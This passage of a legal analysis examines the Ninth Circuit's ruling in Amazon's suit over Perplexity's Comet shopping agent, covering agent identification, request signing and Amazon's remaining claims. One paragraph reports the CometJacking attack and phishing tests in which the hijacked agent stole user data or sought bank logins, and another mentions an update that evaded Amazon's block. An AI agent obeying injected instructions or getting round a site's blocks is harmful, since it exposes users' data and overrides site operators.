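The court decided who enters Amazon's computers for one agent design. Under its reasoning, the answer for other designs would depend largely on where the software runs and who directs it. The first answer in the table is the court's, and the rest are inferences.

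| Design | What contacts the store | Who accesses the store | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, as the court described it | Browser on the user's machine | The user | Court's finding on the preliminary record |
| Purchases through company-run accounts | Most likely the company's own systems | The company | Fairly safe inference |
| Browser on the provider's servers | The provider's servers | Probably the provider | Less certain inference |
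| Agent that acts for days without instructions | Depends on where it runs | Unclear | Court left the question open |

Perplexity's earlier "Buy with Pro" service worked through accounts that Perplexity ran. Its customers did not enter Amazon's store themselves, and Perplexity could not have relied on their permission, because the customers did not own the accounts.

The question is harder to decide when the browser runs on the provider's servers. Wu notes that agents are increasingly moving off users' machines, citing OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on "its own virtual computer". With such an agent, the provider's machines do contact the store, so the court's third premise fails. Cooley warns that agents that don't use the customer's computer as a relay carry more risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and other companies' sites.

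Yet little has changed for the customer, who makes the same request and gets the same kettle. Wu therefore thinks location is a poor test, and would ask here too whether the agent is serving the user or the provider. This criticism is persuasive, because it would be strange if moving a program from one computer to another turned lawful shopping into hacking. The location test's one real advantage is that developers can tell in advance whether they pass it, which matters a good deal under a criminal law.

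One of the two older cases Goldman compares with the ruling is *Cablevision*, a copyright dispute over a service that recorded television programs for customers on the company's equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. By analogy, a customer might be the one who accesses a store even when the browser runs on the provider's servers. The analogy is weaker for an agent that has to find a well-reviewed kettle, because the agent makes part of the choice, whereas a recorder only copies the program the customer chose.

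*Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007) supports the opposite view. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for grabbing scarce tickets, and the brokers ran it. RMG also relayed the brokers' requests through many internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have let Ticketmaster sue only the brokers, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon should win on other grounds.

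One way to reconcile the cases is to distinguish them by who relayed the traffic. RMG carried its customers' traffic to Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity, according to the court, carries none to Amazon. But Perplexity also helps its users by deciding where the Assistant clicks, and a rule based only on traffic would leave that out. Goldman expects courts to examine such help more closely, and thinks a provider that gives enough of it will cross "some undefined and currently invisible line" and become the actor. This will probably lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

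That line is even harder to draw when an agent acts for days without instructions. Suppose a customer tells an agent to keep the house stocked with coffee and then forgets about it. An order placed a month later still carries out the customer's wish, much as a scheduled payment does, and the court's view that a tool isn't a person applies however capable the tool is. But the customer is less involved in each purchase, and ZwillGen expects the distinction between a user's tool and an independent service to become less clear as agents become more autonomous.

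However, a more autonomous agent doesn't necessarily give its maker more control. When a model chooses a coffee on its own, the choice may surprise Perplexity as much as the customer. Perplexity would more clearly be in control if it steered the agent toward brands that paid Perplexity, because the agent would then serve the company's purposes as well as the customer's. An agent on a laptop stops when the customer closes the lid, so developers have good reason to run long tasks on their own servers, where the court's reasoning protects them least.

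### The limits of the ruling, and Amazon's petition

The judges limited their decision to what "access" means under the anti-hacking laws, to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and to the technology as the two companies described it in their filings. They said they weren't creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they didn't decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. In a footnote, they added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms with its own customers. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far.

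Amazon asked for a rehearing en banc, in which a larger group of the court's judges reconsiders a panel's decision. It filed the petition on 18 August, according to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026). MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's objection that the ruling had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter their secure systems.

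That overstates the effect, given the footnote about terms of service. But Amazon was partly right, because Perplexity, which makes the agent, isn't a party to those terms. Amazon had therefore lost its most direct legal recourse against the company.

The court refused the petition on 10 September 2026. The refusal leaves the opinion in force as precedent in the western states, though it doesn't mean that the other judges agree with the panel's reasoning. Amazon has since changed its approach and claims the court was misinformed about what Perplexity's servers do. If Amazon can prove that those servers contact its own, the panel's third premise is false and the question of who enters Amazon's computers is open again.

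## Whether an agent must identify itself, and what a site can do about it

In its letter of October 2025, Amazon told Perplexity to stop "disguising" Comet. That word runs together three duties that a company might owe a website its agent visits:

- to tell the truth about what software is visiting,
- to announce that an agent is acting, and
- to keep the agent out once the site has asked it to leave.

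A company can meet one of these requirements and break the others. Comet can truthfully identify itself by name without disclosing that an AI model is choosing the links, and an agent that identifies itself on every page may still keep using a site after being told to leave.

Amazon's evidence that Perplexity lied is mixed. The Chrome string proves little, since Chromium browsers send one by default. If Shevelenko told Amazon that Comet wasn't "agentic", that would be a much clearer falsehood. Amazon can more easily show that Comet's agent didn't identify itself and that Perplexity kept it in the store after Amazon objected. In its original complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity to change both practices.

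### What Amazon's terms require

Amazon's Agent Terms, part of its Conditions of Use, require an agent to put "Agent/[agent name]" in the user-agent string of every request, according to ConductAtlas, a website that records companies' terms. The agent must not "conceal or obfuscate" that it is an agent, and it may not use Amazon's services if Amazon has asked it to refrain. Amazon has similar rules for the merchants who sell through its store, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*.

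Adding the label would be technically trivial, because a user-agent string can hold several names. For example, Amazon runs a program called Amzn-User, which fetches web pages to answer customers' questions. The sample string Amazon gives web developers contains the program's name as well as Chrome's and Safari's.

A contract with customers is an awkward way to impose these duties, though. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), customers agree to the rules for themselves, their household and anyone else who uses their account. But Perplexity decides what identifying string Comet sends, so a customer's only easy way to obey the rules is to stop using the Assistant.

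An agent's duty to identify itself may come only from a site's terms of use. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argues that Amazon's complaint rests on contractual obligations, which the CFAA wasn't designed to enforce. That seems right about identification, because *Power Ventures* held that breaking a site's terms isn't enough for a CFAA violation. The argument seems less convincing when a site has told the agent to stop accessing it.

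### Amazon's reasons for wanting a label

Amazon's main reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves are security, accurate advertising bills and the fact that other middlemen normally do so. Perplexity's reply to all three is that a store that can recognize agents can shut out its rivals and override its customers' choice of tool. It told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026).

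In Amazon's letter, Kaba cited two press reports about security. One described an attack called CometJacking, which used a simple encoding trick to get past Perplexity's safeguards. A single click on a malicious link could make the Assistant steal its user's personal data. The other covered tests by Brave and the security company Guardio, in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked the user for their bank login without any warning. Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. The terms don't show that Perplexity actually collects this data, and the company says login details stay on the user's device.

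A label wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because a hijacked agent would send the same label as one working normally. But it would let Amazon take precautions, such as asking the customer to confirm an agent's order by phone or suspending one agent while its maker fixes a flaw. Amazon would then be judging the safety of a competitor's product, however, and could use a minor flaw as an excuse for a permanent ban. The evidence supports extra checks better than exclusion, since a check at purchase addresses the danger and lets the customer keep using the agent.

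The billing argument is stronger. A label would make it easy for Amazon to leave the agent's visits off its advertisers' bills. Without one, Amazon has to infer from technical traits which visits were automated, and a wrong guess either overcharges an advertiser or costs Amazon money. But this argument supports only the label, because Amazon can leave labeled visits off the bill and still make the sale.

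Amazon also wants to recognize agents for a more self-interested reason, to protect its advertising business. Advertising brought in $68 billion in 2025, about a tenth of Amazon's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Amazon could use the same label that keeps bills accurate to turn away visitors who ignore its advertising.

Amazon's comparison with food delivery apps and travel agencies fits "Buy with Pro" better than it fits Comet. A delivery app comes between the restaurant and the diner, and often takes a commission, so the restaurant has good reason to want a say in the arrangement. Comet users order through their own accounts, so Amazon still knows who the buyer is, where to send the order and whom to refund. Competition also discourages restaurants from refusing delivery apps, because diners can order from another restaurant instead.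 Amazon is under less pressure of that kind.

Amazon's own practice on other people's websites is more permissive than its Agent Terms. Many sites publish a robots.txt file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Amazon tells web developers that its program Amzn-User might not follow all of these instructions, because users can initiate its actions. Amazon therefore identifies its program but sometimes puts the user's request ahead of the site's instructions, which is close to Perplexity's argument for the Assistant. Fetching a page to answer a question is a smaller intrusion than shopping inside someone's account, however. Amazon also told Judge Chesney in January that its shopping agent differs from Perplexity's and that comparing them was a distraction, according to *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (Mealey's, 2026).

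### How an agent can prove who made it

Even a mandatory label would identify only the agents that comply, because any program can send any user-agent string. Amazon publishes the internet addresses that Amzn-User operates from, so a site can check whether a visitor using that name is genuine. This check wouldn't work for Comet, because its requests come from each customer's own internet connection.

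A cryptographic signature is a better solution. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, have been developing a system for this called Web Bot Auth. An agent's maker publishes a public key and keeps a matching secret key, which is used to sign each request. The site then checks the signature with the public key. An impostor who copies the agent's name still can't produce the signature without the secret key.

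In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent started signing its requests, and Amazon's cloud division added signing to a browser it rents to agent developers. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, began checking such signatures the same year. The method suits agents that run on their maker's servers. A key stored on every Comet user's laptop wouldn't stay secret for long, so Perplexity would probably have to produce the signatures on its own servers. It could do so, since the Assistant already consults those servers before each action, but this would tie Perplexity more closely to each request, which might weaken its argument that only the user enters Amazon's computers.

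A signature doesn't oblige the site to let the agent in. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from OpenAI and Google. If Amazon turns away even an agent that can prove who made it, Perplexity has good reason to think labeling the Assistant would get it blocked.

### What Amazon can still sue over

Rijo concluded from the August ruling that retailers face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". The Ninth Circuit still left Amazon free to enforce its terms, and Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers in *Who's Really at the Keyboard* that they can still bring contract and tort claims. The table gives a simplified list of what Amazon would have to prove for four such claims.

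| Claim | Against whom | What Amazon would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The customer | The customer agreed to the terms and broke them, and this harmed Amazon |
| Interference with contract | Perplexity | Perplexity knew of the customer's contract and intentionally caused a breach or disruption that harmed Amazon |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property) | Perplexity | Perplexity intentionally interfered with Amazon's computers without consent, and damaged them or impaired their working |
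| Circumvention under federal copyright law | Perplexity | Perplexity bypassed a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or supplied a tool designed mainly for that |

None of these claims was in Amazon's original complaint. The simplest is a breach of contract claim against customers. The court's view of the Assistant as a tool supports this claim, because customers who use a forbidden tool break the terms themselves. But Amazon would be suing its own shoppers over goods they had paid for, and it would struggle to show much harm from any one order. Closing a customer's account is a more realistic threat.

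A site can win a contract claim against a company that has agreed to its terms, even if a CFAA claim fails. LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ with the CFAA in 2022, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles and using fake accounts. According to Ropes & Gray, the two companies then agreed to a judgment against hiQ for $500,000 and a permanent ban. Amazon can't simply make the same claim, because Perplexity isn't a party to the Conditions of Use.

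A claim for interference with contract avoids that problem because it applies to outsiders who cause a breach. Perplexity has known about the Agent Terms since at least August 2025, if Amazon's version of events is right, and customers break the labeling rule because of how Perplexity built Comet. But in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that interfering with a contract that either side may end at will is unlawful only if the conduct was wrongful for some other reason. Perplexity could argue that an Amazon account is such a contract. Hacking would clearly qualify as a separate wrong, but the Ninth Circuit has found that Perplexity probably didn't commit it.

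A claim of trespass to chattels looks weak. In 2000 eBay used one to stop Bidder's Edge, whose software was sending eBay's site up to 100,000 requests a day. But in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had sent mass emails to Intel's staff, because the emails hadn't damaged the company's computers or slowed them down. The court also refused to count as harm the effort Intel spent blocking the emails. An agent making a purchase probably burdens Amazon's servers about as much as a person would, and most of the losses Amazon has described are the costs of detecting and blocking Comet.

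The copyright claim would fit the alleged update of August 2025, which got past Amazon's barrier within a day. Reddit sued Perplexity on a similar theory in October 2025, alleging that Perplexity and several data-scraping companies had evaded Google's defenses to reach Reddit posts in search results. Amazon would have to show that its barrier protected copyrighted works. Product photos and descriptions are often copyrighted, but Amazon shows them to anyone with a browser. A customer's order history is private, but it consists mostly of facts, which copyright doesn't cover.

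Amazon can use technical measures to block agents without winning any of these claims, and the August ruling doesn't require it to serve every visitor. Sheridan and colleagues recommend better bot detection, stronger login checks and limits on how quickly an account can make purchases. They also advise retailers to record every block and every attempt to get around it, since those records could later serve as evidence. However, stores and agent developers keep adapting to each other's methods, and a store will lock out real people more often as it tries more aggressively to detect unlabeled agents.

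### The amended complaint of September 2026

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September 2026, eleven days after the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case. According to Constantin, the new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Interference with contract would be the natural way to bring such a claim against Perplexity.

Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, alleging that Perplexity's servers contradict what it told the judges. This accusation may matter more than the move to contract law, because the judges relied on both companies' descriptions of how Comet works. If Amazon now means that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, it will have to explain why its own expert said otherwise, or what has changed since.

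Amazon doesn't need to prove the allegation right away. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally assumes that the complaint's factual claims are true and decides whether the conduct they describe would break the law. A specific allegation about the servers could therefore prevent an anti-hacking claim from being dismissed before Amazon can demand Perplexity's technical records.

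### The block on Meta's Muse

Amazon had meanwhile started to block an agent from Meta, a much larger company than Perplexity. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that can make purchases for its users. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the service, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a pop-up saying that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

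The pop-up's wording helps Amazon. Few people read a store's terms, but a customer who sees the pop-up and tries again can hardly claim ignorance of the rule.

Amazon's objections to Muse resemble its objections to Comet. According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon also said Muse scraped account data and bypassed the personalized parts of its shopping pages. Meta hadn't responded to press questions about the block by 21 September, but at Muse's launch it said the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because anything a user shares goes into secure storage that the agent can use without seeing.

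Amazon complains that Muse stores customers' passwords, while Meta says the AI model can't read them. Both can be true, because Meta's computers could store a password without the model having access to it.

Another difference from Comet is that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot, so Meta's computers probably contact Amazon's directly. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, that makes it easier to argue that Meta itself accesses Amazon's computers, and Meta has already refused a request to stay out. Amazon may therefore have a better anti-hacking case against Meta than it had against Perplexity.

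Amazon said it expected to "find ways to partner" with other companies' agents, according to Customer Experience Dive, but complained that they often get prices and delivery estimates wrong and lack the customer's shopping history. The last complaint fits agents that browse without logging in. An agent logged into a customer's account can look up past orders, but Amazon objects to that too.
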